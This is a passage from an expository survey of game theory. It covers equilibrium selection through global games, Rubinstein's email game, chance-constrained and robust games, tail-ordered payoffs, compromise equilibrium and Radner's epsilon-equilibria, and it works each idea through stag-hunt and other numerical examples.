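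With more than two players, global games and tracing can give different answers. Suppose it takes three hunters to catch a stag, which is then worth 1 to each, and a hare is worth 0.35. Under the global-games short cut, a hunter thinks it equally likely that neither, one or both of his partners will hunt stag. The chance of both is 1/3, which is less than 0.35, so he hunts hare. Van Damme and Carlsson get the same answer in their paper on stag hunts. The tracing procedure starts from the guess that each partner will hunt stag with probability 0.65. The chance of both is then about 0.42, so each hunter plans to hunt stag and has no reason to change his plan as the procedure continues.

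### Shared and private uncertainty

Payoff uncertainty narrows several equilibria to one only when players' information differs, as it does in the investment game. Suppose instead that both investors know only that t is equally likely to be −2 or 3. They can then use the mean, 0.5, as with the stag of uncertain value, so both equilibria remain. The same is true of any shared distribution with a mean between 0 and 1, however wide, whereas an error of just 0.01 in private estimates can leave only one equilibrium.

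People usually have some information of both kinds. Morris and Shin add a public forecast of t, whose error has standard deviation τ. There is a unique equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the left-hand side is larger than this, some forecasts lead to several equilibria. With τ at 0.2, for example, σ can be no more than about 0.13 if every forecast is to lead to a single equilibrium. If the public forecast becomes twice as precise, so that τ is 0.1, the limit on σ falls to about 0.034, and the private estimates must be almost four times as precise as before. Better public information can therefore bring back the multiple equilibria that private information had ruled out.

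Public information has a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose τ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and the public forecast is 1/3. By Morris and Shin's formula, players invest only if their best estimate of t, after combining the forecast with their private information, is above about 0.82. If the forecast is 2/3, the threshold is only about 0.18. Each player reacts both to the forecast and to the fact that the other player has seen it.

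Morris and Shin cite some indirect evidence for this effect from Michael Chwe's study of television advertising during the Super Bowl. Advertisers paid an unusually high price per viewer to reach such a large audience, and Chwe found that those who did sold products that people want partly because others have them, such as Macintosh computers and beer. A product such as batteries gains less from viewers knowing that everyone else has seen the advertisement.

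Public information can also come from the players. If investors trade on their private estimates, the market price reflects some of what they know. Suppose the price is a public forecast whose error is always twice the private error. With σ at 0.1, the left-hand side of the condition is about 3.5 and the equilibrium is unique. With σ at 0.05, it is about 13.9 and there can be several equilibria again. In this case, more accurate private estimates make multiple equilibria more likely, because they also make the price more accurate.

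George-Marios Angeletos and co-authors have studied how multiple equilibria return through prices and through policies that signal what a government knows. In *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, Angeletos and Pavan (2012) respond by looking for predictions that hold whichever equilibrium the players reach, instead of trying to identify a single one.

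### The email game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989), the players' information differs because messages can get lost. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. In a version with the investment payoffs, t is −1 on a bad day and 0.4 on a good day, the two kinds of day are equally likely, and Adam learns which kind it is. On a good day his computer sends a message to Ben's, which automatically confirms receipt. Adam's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees how many messages his own computer has sent.

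Adam stays out on a bad day. If Ben hears nothing, a bad day is much more likely than a lost message, so he stays out too. Now suppose that Adam's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost or Ben's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because Ben's computer could reply only if the message arrived. Adam therefore thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that Ben has heard nothing and is staying out. Investing is worth less than 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so Adam stays out.

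Ben can reason the same way if he has sent one reply and heard nothing back, and the argument extends to any number of messages. The players still stay out after fifty messages, even though both know that the day is good, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

The conclusion would change if a good day were worth 0.6. After one unanswered message, Adam would then be willing to invest if he expected Ben to invest on hearing from him. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) explain the difference in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. They call an equilibrium p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best reply whenever he thinks the others will play their parts with probability at least p. Staying out is p-dominant at p = 0.4 when a good day is worth 0.4, but needs p = 0.6 when it is worth 0.6. They compare this minimum p with the game's belief potential, a measure of how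 far doubts can spread among the players, which is about ½ in the email game. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for a p below the belief potential, it is the only one left. The test also works in games with more than two actions.

*Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when the messages are timed more realistically and when there are more than two players. But the conclusion depends on how the players communicate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players instead of leaving one to tell the other. Suppose the mediator writes to Adam and Ben separately on good days, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. If Adam gets his message, he is 99 per cent sure that Ben got one too. Investing on receipt is then worth 0.4 − 0.01, so it is an equilibrium for both to invest when they hear from the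 mediator. They coordinate with far fewer levels of knowledge than in Rubinstein's game, where fifty messages were not enough.

### Different perturbations, different outcomes

In 2007 the economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz turned this sensitivity into a general objection. They proved that if payoffs can vary enough, any action that survives the repeated elimination of dominated strategies can become the only rational choice after a small change in the player's beliefs. When t is known to be 0.4, for example, this is true of both investing and staying out. The change is small in the sense that beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about others' beliefs and so on stay almost the same for as many levels as we like. Two theorists who assume different small changes may therefore select opposite outcomes.

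The email game illustrates this if we replace the bad day with a wonderful one, on which t is 2 and investing is always best. Adam's computer now writes to Ben's only on ordinary days, when t is 0.4, and each message has a 60 per cent chance of getting lost. Adam invests on a wonderful day. If Ben hears nothing, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the day is wonderful, which is enough for him to invest. If Adam's first message gets no reply, he thinks there is a 71 per cent chance that Ben heard nothing and is investing. Investing is then worth at least 0.4 − 0.29 = 0.11 to Adam, so he invests too, and the reasoning continues as before.

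Suppose twenty messages arrive in each of the two stories. Adam and Ben both know that t is 0.4, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for about twenty levels. Yet they must stay out in Rubinstein's version and must invest in this one. The difference comes from another kind of day, even though both know that today is not that kind.

Supporters of risk dominance have a partial answer. The second story works only if wonderful days are fairly common, with a probability of at least about 15 per cent, and an exchange of twenty messages would be extremely rare. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris developed a stricter test of robustness, which Morris and Shin describe. An equilibrium passes if, whenever the payoffs are almost certain to be the original ones, there is an equilibrium in which players almost always act as they do in the one being tested. In two-by-two games the risk-dominant equilibrium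 passes.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small change. Kajii and Morris count a change as small if unusual payoffs are improbable before anyone receives any information. Weinstein and Yildiz judge it by the beliefs players hold when they choose. An outsider who observes a single game may know little about how those beliefs arose, and would then have no good reason to rule out the perturbations Weinstein and Yildiz consider.

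### More than two actions

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the global-games result to any number of players and actions, provided each player wants to do more when the others do more. As the errors vanish, only one combination of strategies survives, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin report an example of this with just two players and four actions. They also describe a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the others. In such games, players would need to know a lot about each other's sources of information to work out what to do.

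In 2025 Veiel found a condition for uniqueness in two-player games with errors in several dimensions. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) describes the result and builds on it. Uniqueness fails when the game contains a certain kind of cycle, in which the players take turns switching to actions that give them higher payoffs and eventually return to where they started. Each step of reasoning in the investment game moved the players closer to ½, but in a cycle the steps can repeat for ever.

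Golden proved that there are no such cycles if each payoff is the product of two numbers, one for the player's own action and one for the other player's. Suppose the numbers for low, medium and high effort are 0, 1 and 3 when the player makes the effort, and −1, 1 and 2 when the partner does. If the partner makes a low effort, the player's payoffs from the three levels are 0, −1 and −3, so low effort is best. The payoffs are 0, 1 and 3 against medium effort, and 0, 2 and 6 against high effort, so high effort is best in both cases.

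Golden's rank-one condition, combined with Veiel's theorem, guarantees uniqueness for any number of actions, and games close enough to this form also have no cycles. But intermediate actions, such as medium effort in the example, are never best replies in a game of this form, so the condition excludes the many jobs where it is best to match a partner's pace. Weakening the condition even slightly can allow cycles, as Golden shows with a game of three actions per player whose payoffs are sums of two such products.

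### Watching the other player prepare

All these theories assume that players cannot observe each other's choices at all before making their own. Kuhle (2026), *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, drops this assumption and derives the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Two hunters each prepare for either stag or hare. Each then looks at the other's equipment from a distance and gets a signal that is right with probability q. If both want to go ahead, they hunt. If either wants to call it off, both start again, and their eventual payoffs are discounted by a factor δ for each restart.

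Without mistakes, both equilibria survive. But suppose Ben normally prepares for hare, and in 1 per cent of rounds prepares for stag by mistake and goes ahead with the hunt. Adam can then prepare for stag every time and hunt only when he sees that Ben has stag equipment. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. In one of Kuhle's examples, a shared stag gives a payoff of 4, hunting hare gives 2.9 if both do it and 3 if only one does, and hunting stag alone gives 0.1, so hare is risk-dominant by a wide margin.

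If both q and δ are 0.999, waiting for Ben's mistake is worth about 3.35 to Adam, compared with 2.9 from hunting hare, so he should wait, although he will need about 90 rounds on average. If the signal is right only 99 per cent of the time, Adam will be wrong half the times he thinks he sees stag equipment. Waiting is then worth about 1.95, so he should hunt hare.

Kuhle proved that as signals become more precise and hunters lose less from delays, the probability that they share a stag approaches 1 in every equilibrium, as long as both make such mistakes with some fixed probability. The figures show how precise the signals and how small the losses may have to be when mistakes are rare. The mistakes also have to be independent from one round to the next, so a hunter can't learn from one round whether his partner is prone to them.

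The result also depends on each hunter's power to call off the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without a penalty, Adam can no longer wait safely, because Ben may force a hunt while Adam is the only one equipped for stag. All three equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt then return. If the penalty is more than the 3 that a lone hare hunter can get, nobody who has prepared for hare will force a hunt, and the hunters almost always end up sharing a stag. But Kuhle found that the hare equilibrium can remain if the penalty is only 0.01.

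## Satisficing as a way to judge risky payoffs

The theories of equilibrium selection described so far judge an uncertain payoff by its average. A hunter with a family to feed may care more about what he can rely on. He can pick a confidence level, say 90 per cent, and rank his actions by the highest payoff each one reaches with at least that probability. At 90 per cent confidence, the three stags that average 4 are no longer equal. The certain one counts as 4, the 5-or-3 stag as 3 and the 8-or-0 stag as 0.

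### Games with random payoffs

The method began in the 1950s, when Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were planning heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose sales depended on the weather. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but the "clairvoyant malevolence" of such an opponent did not seem to fit. The company also wanted to meet all demand, which would have been impossible in some winters. The planners therefore assigned probabilities to the weather and required the plan to work almost always. Such a requirement, which must hold with at least a stated probability, is called a chance constraint.

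Charnes, Kirby and Raike (1968), in *Zero-zero chance-constrained games*, were among the first to take the idea into game theory. In a chance-constrained game, each player maximises the payoff level that he can reach with a stated probability. The early work was about two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, suppose a smuggler can use a mountain pass or a road, and a customs officer can watch only one of them. The smuggler earns, at the officer's expense:

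| | Officer watches the pass | Officer watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggler takes the pass** | 0 | 0 to 10, all amounts equally likely |
| **Smuggler takes the road** | 5 | 0 to 5, all amounts equally likely |

The smuggler takes the pass with probability x and hopes to earn at least b, where b is at most 5. He succeeds with probability 1 − x if the officer watches the pass, and with probability x(1 − b/10) + (1 − x)(1 − b/5) if the officer watches the road. He wants the highest b for which both probabilities are at least 0.9.

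This is awkward to solve directly because x and b multiply each other. Charnes and colleagues note that the plans satisfying such constraints may not form a convex set, meaning that a blend of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable, and this defeats the standard methods. But if we fix b and look for the x that gives the most confidence, we have a linear programme, which is easy to solve:

| Level b | Best chance of taking the pass | Confidence of earning b |
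|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 0.53 | 0.10 | 90% |

Cassidy, Field and Kirby (1972), in *Solution of a Satisficing Model for Random Payoff Games*, showed that this search always works. The answer is the level b at which the greatest available confidence equals the required confidence. Each trial value of b needs its own linear programme, but this maximum falls as b rises, so a computer can narrow down the answer quickly.

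The criterion makes the smuggler very cautious. A smuggler who optimised would take the pass a third of the time and average 3.33 whichever route the officer watched, but if the officer watched the pass, the smuggler would get nothing one time in three. A smuggler who wants 90 per cent confidence takes the pass only one time in ten. He can count on 0.53 with that confidence, but the average he can guarantee drops from 3.33 to 2.75.

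The best figures that the two players can guarantee also need not be equal. The lowest limit on his losses that the officer can guarantee with 90 per cent confidence is 5, which he achieves by always watching the pass. *Random-payoff two-person zero-sum game with joint chance constraints* proves, for a related model, that the minimising player's figure is never below the maximising player's. The two are equal only under extra assumptions.

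Cassidy, Field and Kirby called their criterion "satisficing", but the smuggler is still maximising something. A satisficer in Simon's sense would fix both the payoff and the confidence level, then accept any plan that met them. If he wanted to earn 0.4 with 90 per cent confidence, he could use the pass at any rate from zero to one time in ten. The criterion borrows from satisficing the idea of a standard that a payoff has to meet, but it differs from expected-payoff theory in what it maximises. A player with a definite need can instead fix the payoff and maximise the confidence, which takes a single linear programme.

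### More players and normal payoffs

Singh, Jouini and Lisser (2015), in *Existence of Nash equilibrium for Chance-Constrained Games*, extended the criterion to any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. They had wholesale electricity markets in mind, where wind power and uncertain demand make firms' payoffs random. If a payoff follows a normal distribution, the level it reaches with a given confidence is

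mean − z × (standard deviation),

where z is 0 at 50 per cent confidence, 1.28 at 90 per cent, 1.64 at 95 per cent and 2.33 at 99 per cent.

When players randomise, Singh and colleagues first average the payoffs over the players' random choices, then find the level. This suits people who play many times while the unknown payoffs stay the same, such as hunters who go out all season in a forest where the deer may be fat or thin that year. But in the smuggler's game, the confidence also covered the randomness in the players' choices, which suits a game played once.

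Singh and colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that the game has an equilibrium if all the payoffs are independent and normally distributed and every player's confidence level is at least 50 per cent. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The theorem guarantees that one exists if every player always has a best reply, a small change in the others' strategies never makes a poor reply the best, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply.

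The confidence level affects whether a player gains from mixing actions. Suppose two actions have independent payoffs, each with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. At 90 per cent confidence, each action counts as 2.72. An even mixture has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.71, because the two risks partly cancel, so it counts as 3.09. Mixing two equally good actions never hurts a player with this confidence level. At 10 per cent confidence, z is −1.28, so the player prefers more spread. Each action then counts as 5.28 and the mixture as only 4.91.

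A game between players like this may have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose winning pays 1 on average and losing pays −1, with independent normal errors of the same size in every payoff. If both players' confidence levels are below 50 per cent, neither will ever randomise, because they prefer more spread and mixing reduces it. But if neither randomises, one of them is losing and would do better to switch.

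Singh and colleagues also proved a version for correlated payoffs from a wider family of distributions, for confidence levels above 50 per cent. Singh and Lisser, in *Variational inequality formulation for the games with random payoffs*, did the same for players who choose from a continuous range, such as firms deciding how much electricity to produce. The family includes the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. An optimiser therefore has no expected payoff to maximise, but a player can still look for a reliable level.

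### The stag hunt at 90 per cent confidence

Now let the value of a shared stag be normal, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of s, while a hare is still worth exactly 3. Each hunter has only one random payoff in his table. Singh and colleagues show that in such a game we can replace the random payoff by its level and solve the result as an ordinary game. A shared stag counts as 4 − 1.28s, so a hunter should go for stag only if the chance that the other does so is at least

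3 / (4 − 1.28s).

The last column of this table gives the answer for a single hunt, where the chance of being left alone counts towards the 10 per cent that a hunter is willing to disregard.

| Standard deviation s | A shared stag counts as | Chance of a partner needed, averaging over choices first | Chance of a partner needed, single hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 3.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
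| 0.5 | 3.36 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 3.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no chance is high enough | no chance is high enough |

Once s exceeds about 0.78, a shared stag counts as less than a hare, although it is still worth 4 on average. The stag equilibrium disappears, so the hunters no longer face a choice between equilibria, but they get less on average than they would from sharing a stag. With a smaller s, both equilibria survive and the hunters still have to coordinate, but hunting stag takes more trust than it would if the payoff were certain. In a single hunt, it takes a lot of trust even when the stag is certain to be worth 4, because a hunter with more than a one in ten chance of being alone can't rely on getting anything.

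Confidence levels below 50 per cent have the opposite effect. At 10 per cent, a shared stag counts as 4 + 1.28s, and in the version that averages over choices first, the chance needed falls to 0.65 when s is 0.5 and to 0.57 when s is 1. If s is above about 1.56, the stag counts as more than 6 and becomes risk-dominant. In a single hunt with s at 0.5, a hunter with this confidence level would hunt stag even if the chance of being joined were only slightly above 10 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, a hunter who averages over choices first behaves like an optimiser, because the median of a normal distribution is its mean.

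These results depend on the confidence level each player wants, which nobody can work out from the game. Hunters who want 95 per cent confidence give up on the stag once s exceeds 0.61, and hunters who want 99 per cent give up once it exceeds 0.43. If s is 0.7 and the two hunters want 90 and 95 per cent, the second will take a hare whatever the first does, so the first has to take one too. Some players have a reason to choose a particular level. An oil company may have a policy about how often it can run short, and a hunter may know how much his family eats. But Singh and colleagues take each player's confidence level as given, and two hunters without such a reason could reasonably settle on 85 or 95 per cent.

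### Storms and boars

The criterion also breaks two of the three conditions behind expected utility theory. A hunter who uses 90 per cent confidence prefers a 92 per cent chance of 5 to a certain 3, because the gamble counts as 5. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a storm will ruin the day and leave him with nothing. The certain 3 becomes a 95 per cent chance of 3, which still counts as 3, but the gamble becomes an 87.4 per cent chance of 5, which falls below 90 per cent and counts as 0. He now prefers the 3, even though the storm affects both options equally.

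Expected utility theory rules this reversal out. The reversal also makes for poor planning, since the hunter would choose the 3 the night before and change his mind in the morning when he saw a clear sky. Satisficing also violates a second condition, that no prospect is infinitely better than another. It treats a gamble between 5 and 0 as either 5 or 0, so no such gamble is exactly as good as a certain 3.

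Someone who doesn't accept the expected-utility axioms may not mind that the criterion violates them. Its other flaw is harder to dismiss, because it ignores how bad the worst tenth of outcomes is. A 5 per cent chance of being killed by a boar counts the same as a 5 per cent chance of coming home empty-handed, since neither affects the level. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016) avoids this by using conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If the stag payoff is normally distributed, its worst tenth averages 4 − 1.75s, so on this measure the stag equilibrium disappears when s reaches 0.57. Conditional value at risk doesn't satisfy all the expected-utility axioms either.

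### Whole distributions as payoffs

Any single number leaves out most of a distribution. Stefan Rass and co-authors proposed using the whole distribution as the payoff and ranking distributions directly. Their ranking, the tail order, is meant for losses, in fields such as computer security. It compares the average of the nth power of the loss under each distribution, for every n beyond some point. When n is large, the highest losses dominate these averages. If there are only finitely many possible losses, the better-ranked distribution is therefore the one that makes the highest loss less likely, however slight the difference, and the next-highest loss matters only if there is a tie. Bürgin (2020), in *Distribution-Valued Games*, calls such preferences maximally risk-averse.

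Rass had concluded that games with these preferences always have equilibria. Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth (2021), in *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences*, found a small game that has none. Read as a contest between an attacker who wants high losses and a defender who wants low ones, it gives these percentage chances of losing 1, 2 and 3:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | 30, 20, 50 | 60, 30, 10 |
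| **Attack 2** | 80, 10, 10 | 30, 20, 50 |

Both players look first at the chance of losing 3. If only that chance mattered, the only equilibrium would be for each player to choose each of his two actions with equal probability, which makes the chance 30 per cent. Neither player can change that chance by switching, so both then consider the chance of losing 2. Against an even mixture of defences, that chance is 25 per cent for attack 1 and 15 per cent for attack 2, so the attacker prefers attack 1 to mixing. Once he stops mixing, the defender will want to change too. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because the even mixture was the only candidate.

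The example isn't unusual. Bürgin found that when the payoff distributions have finitely many outcomes, almost all tail-ordered games have an equilibrium only if they have one in pure strategies. The stag hunt would meet this condition, but games in which players need to be unpredictable would not. The tail order can also fail to rank two distributions. Bürgin and colleagues constructed pairs of smooth, single-peaked distributions for which the order of the averages keeps reversing forever as n grows. A player who can compare all the payoffs from pure strategies may therefore still be unable to compare some mixtures.

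In *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2022), Rass, König and colleagues, a group that includes both the theory's proposers and its critics, corrected the theory. They limit it to distributions with piecewise polynomial densities, which the tail order can always rank. They also replace Nash equilibrium with a lexicographic equilibrium, which deals with the players' goals in order of priority. But a player may still be able to do better on a lower-priority goal by deviating, as the attacker could, and an equilibrium is supposed to leave no player wanting to deviate.

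### Planning for the worst

So far the players have known the payoff distributions. In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced robust games, in which players know only a set of possible payoff tables. As Loizou describes it, each player takes the others' strategies as given and maximises his worst-case expected payoff, averaging over any randomising but assuming the worst about the table. If the hunters know only that a shared stag is worth between 3.2 and 5, they treat it as worth 3.2, and each needs a 94 per cent chance that the other will hunt stag.

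*Playing games in an uncertain world* (2014) proves that equilibria exist in a similar model, where the players have a finite list of possible games. In this model too, a zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum. In one example, the same pair of actions makes the column player pay the row player 1 in the first game and 0 in the second. The row player counts on getting 0 and the column player expects to pay 1, so each plans for a different game.

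*Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) includes an intermediate case, where players know the mean and variance of the uncertain quantities but not the shape of their distribution. The highest level that a hunter with this knowledge can be 90 per cent confident of reaching is 4 − 3s, whatever the shape. The stag equilibrium then disappears when s exceeds 0.33, compared with 0.78 when he knows that the distribution is normal. However, Loizou proves that not knowing the shape makes no difference to players who know the mean payoffs and care only about averages.

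Planning for the worst case can be a mistake when that case is very unlikely or only slightly bad. If a shared stag could be worth anything from 2.9 to 100, a robust player takes the hare to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. This brings back the assumption that nature is malevolent, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds had tried to remove. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) raise a similar objection in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*. If two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs, and each maximises its worst-case payoff, both shut down.

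### Robust satisficing

In the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, a decision-maker starts with a best estimate and a payoff that he needs. He then chooses the action that would still deliver that payoff under the largest error in the estimate. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing, although it also maximises the error that a choice can tolerate.

Suppose a hunter in a strange forest is sure of his partner and estimates the payoff from a shared stag at 4 and from a hare at 3. He thinks the stag estimate could be off by four times as much as the hare estimate. If he needs a payoff of 2, the hare estimate can be up to 1 too high and the stag estimate up to 2 too high. Dividing the stag's margin by 4 to make the two comparable gives 0.5, so the hare is the more robust choice. If he needs 2.8, the hare's margin is 0.2 and the stag's is 1.2, or 0.3 after dividing by 4, so he should hunt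 stag. A higher required payoff can therefore favour the less familiar option.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of robust satisficing, argues that it is the old worst-case rule in another form, and that it covers only values near an estimate that may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. Ben-Haim replies that a worst-case rule requires knowing the worst case, and his method doesn't. The objection about the estimate is harder to answer, especially in a game, because allowing for a thin stag doesn't help a hunter who is wrongly sure that his partner will cooperate.

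### Compromise equilibrium

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's own proposal is to compare each action with what the player could have had. A player in their model has a set of possible beliefs about the unknown features of the game, and may be unable to say which is more likely. For each belief, the loss from an action is

(payoff of the best action under that belief) − (payoff of this action).

The player chooses the action with the smallest maximum loss, taking the other players' strategies as known. If everyone does this and updates each of their beliefs by Bayes' rule where possible, the result is a perfect compromise equilibrium. If each player has only one belief, this is a standard Bayesian equilibrium.

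If the stag is worth between 2.9 and 100, a hunter who is sure of his partner could lose at most 0.1 by hunting stag but up to 97 by hunting hare, so he hunts stag. More generally, if the hunters can't randomise, each acts as though the stag were worth the midpoint of its range. A stag worth anything from 0 to 8 then gives the same two equilibria as a stag certain to be worth 4, although a robust player would reject it.

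This approach also reduces the problem of arbitrary thresholds. The calculation determines the size of the compromise, so no one has to choose a confidence level, although someone still has to set the range. In some games the compromise is very small. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk consider two firms that choose how much to produce without knowing the demand. If the height and slope of the demand curve could each be 5 per cent higher or lower than expected, each firm produces about a quarter of one per cent more than it would if it knew that demand was as expected. Not knowing the demand costs each firm at most about 1 per cent of a monopolist's profit.

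The concept can also add equilibria. In their example of a used-car market, a seller knows whether a car is good and a buyer can pay for an inspection. Suppose the price is 10, and an inspection costs the buyer 1 and the seller 4. In equilibrium the seller offers only good cars, but the buyer still inspects, because one of his initial beliefs was that the car is certainly bad. He can't use Bayes' rule to update that belief when a car is offered, since the seller never offers a bad car. He may therefore draw various conclusions from the offer, and any inspection rate between about 71 and 90 per cent is part of some equilibrium.

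A well-known flaw of judging actions by their largest loss is that an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag is worth either 1 or 7. A hunter who is sure of his partner and can't randomise risks losing 2 by hunting stag and 4 by hunting hare, so he hunts stag. Now give him a trap that yields 6 if the stag is worth 1 and nothing if it is worth 7. He now risks losing 5 by hunting stag, because the trap could have yielded 6 instead of 1. He still risks losing only 4 by hunting hare, and would risk losing 7 by using the trap, so he hunts hare. An expected-utility maximiser would never switch from stag to hare because of a trap he doesn't use.

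Letting the hunters randomise creates a different difficulty. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that every finite game then has a compromise equilibrium, but in the stag hunt it may not be the one the hunters would like. If the stag is again worth anything from 0 to 8, a hunter who is sure of his partner can limit his largest loss to 1.875 by hunting stag with probability 5/8, compared with 3 if he always hunts stag. But his partner can then no longer be sure of him, and the partner's best compromise is to hunt stag with probability 0.4. The first hunter's reply to that is about 0.06, and the reply to 0.06 is never to hunt stag. Each hunter's hedge against a worthless stag makes him a less reliable partner, so the only equilibrium left is for both to hunt hare.

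## Equilibria in which good enough replies suffice

Players in chance-constrained and robust games judge payoffs in unusual ways, but each still picks the best reply by his own measure. Other theorists relax this requirement and count a combination of strategies as an equilibrium if each player's reply to the others is good enough, even when he has a better one.

The economist Roy Radner introduced the best-known version, the epsilon-equilibrium, in 1980 in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (reprinted 2009). In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon (ε), by changing only their own strategy. A Nash equilibrium is an epsilon-equilibrium with ε equal to zero.

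### Cartels with a known end

Radner's firms sell the same product for a fixed number of seasons, and the price falls as their total output rises. They would all earn more if they agreed to hold output down, but exact optimisers can't keep such an agreement. In the last season each firm gains by producing more, since nobody can punish it afterwards. If every firm will cheat in the last season anyway, a firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

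Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 12 minus their total output. In a cartel, each makes 3 units and earns 18 a season, compared with 16 if they compete. A firm that cheats on the cartel can earn at most 20.25, by making 4.5 units, for a gain of 2.25. Radner measured payoffs as averages per season, and with 23 seasons left, a single gain of 2.25 raises a firm's average by just under 0.1. If both firms are content with an average within 0.1 of the best they could get, they can collude for the first 78 of 100 seasons and compete for the last 22, or stop colluding at any earlier date. Radner found that when an industry's life is long compared with the number of firms, there are equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given duration.

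Larger cartels are harder to sustain. With ten firms in the same market, each cartel member earns 3.6 a season and can raise that to 10.89 by cheating, so the cartel has to end after season 28. In a market that lasted 50 seasons, ten firms couldn't sustain the full cartel at all. Radner's second result is that when the number of firms is large relative to the number of seasons, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

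The size of a gain depends on when the player measures it. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other gets −1. Suppose they play 100 rounds, each worth 5 per cent less to them than the one before, and both plan to cooperate until somebody defects. When a player measures the gain in the first round, defecting in the last round adds only 0.006 to a total of almost 40 from cooperating throughout. When the player measures it in the last round, defecting adds 1 to the 2 from cooperating.

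Mailath and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. At every point in the game, each player's payoff from then on, valued at that moment, must be within ε of the best he can get. If ε is below 1 and nobody randomises, the players never cooperate, because the backward argument applies again. Radner had considered a similar test, but he averaged payoffs over the remaining seasons, so one season's gain was still small if the end was far off.

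The stricter test seems right for players who can change their minds, because someone who could gain 1 today has little reason to care that the same gain seemed worth only 0.006 long ago. In a game of fixed length, the difference between the tests also disappears as ε shrinks. With 100 rounds and ε below 0.006, even the looser test rules out cooperation.

### Epsilon as doubt about the payoffs

An epsilon can also measure how unsure we are of the payoffs. Suppose an analyst's model of a game may misstate any payoff by up to d. Take any Nash equilibrium of the true game and any player who considers changing his strategy alone. Then:

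- his modelled payoff from staying is at least his true payoff from staying, minus d;
- his true payoff from staying is at least his true payoff from changing, because he is in a Nash equilibrium;
- his true payoff from changing is at least his modelled payoff from changing, minus d.

At a Nash equilibrium of the true game, a player could gain at most 2d in the model by changing strategy. Every such equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the model, with ε = 2d.

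Suppose that in a model of the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 2.6 to each hunter on average and a hare is worth 3. Both hunting stag is not an equilibrium in the model, because a hunter who switches to hare gains 0.4. But if each figure may be off by 0.25, the stag could really be worth 2.85 and the hare 2.75, which would make sharing a stag an equilibrium. An analyst who sets ε at 0.5, and so accepts any outcome in which no hunter can gain more than 0.5 by switching, will include this outcome.

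Mailath and colleagues prove the converse for strategies that don't randomise. If an outcome is an epsilon-equilibrium of the model, we can turn it into a Nash equilibrium by raising each player's payoff there by ε/2 and lowering his payoff from every lone deviation by ε/2. This can fail when players randomise. If a hunter whose partner always takes hare goes after stag one day in ten, he loses only 0.3 on average, but errors of up to 0.15 in the payoffs could not make hunting stag alone as good as taking hare.

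Players whose replies seem only good enough may in fact be optimising perfectly, on payoffs that the analyst has slightly wrong. David Levine takes this view in *You Can Fool Some of the People…*, a chapter of his book on behavioural economics, and suggests judging Nash equilibrium by how much money players lose by not making their best replies. His example is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If responders care only about money, the proposer should offer about 5 cents, but in experiments many offer $5. Although these offers are far from the prediction, the players lost an average of only $0.99 each. Most of the loss fell on proposers who had misjudged the chance of a refusal.

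Levine acknowledges that the trouble with approximate equilibrium is "that it makes too many predictions". For example, with an ε of $0.99, it is an approximate equilibrium if half the offers are $5, and also if every offer is 5 cents.

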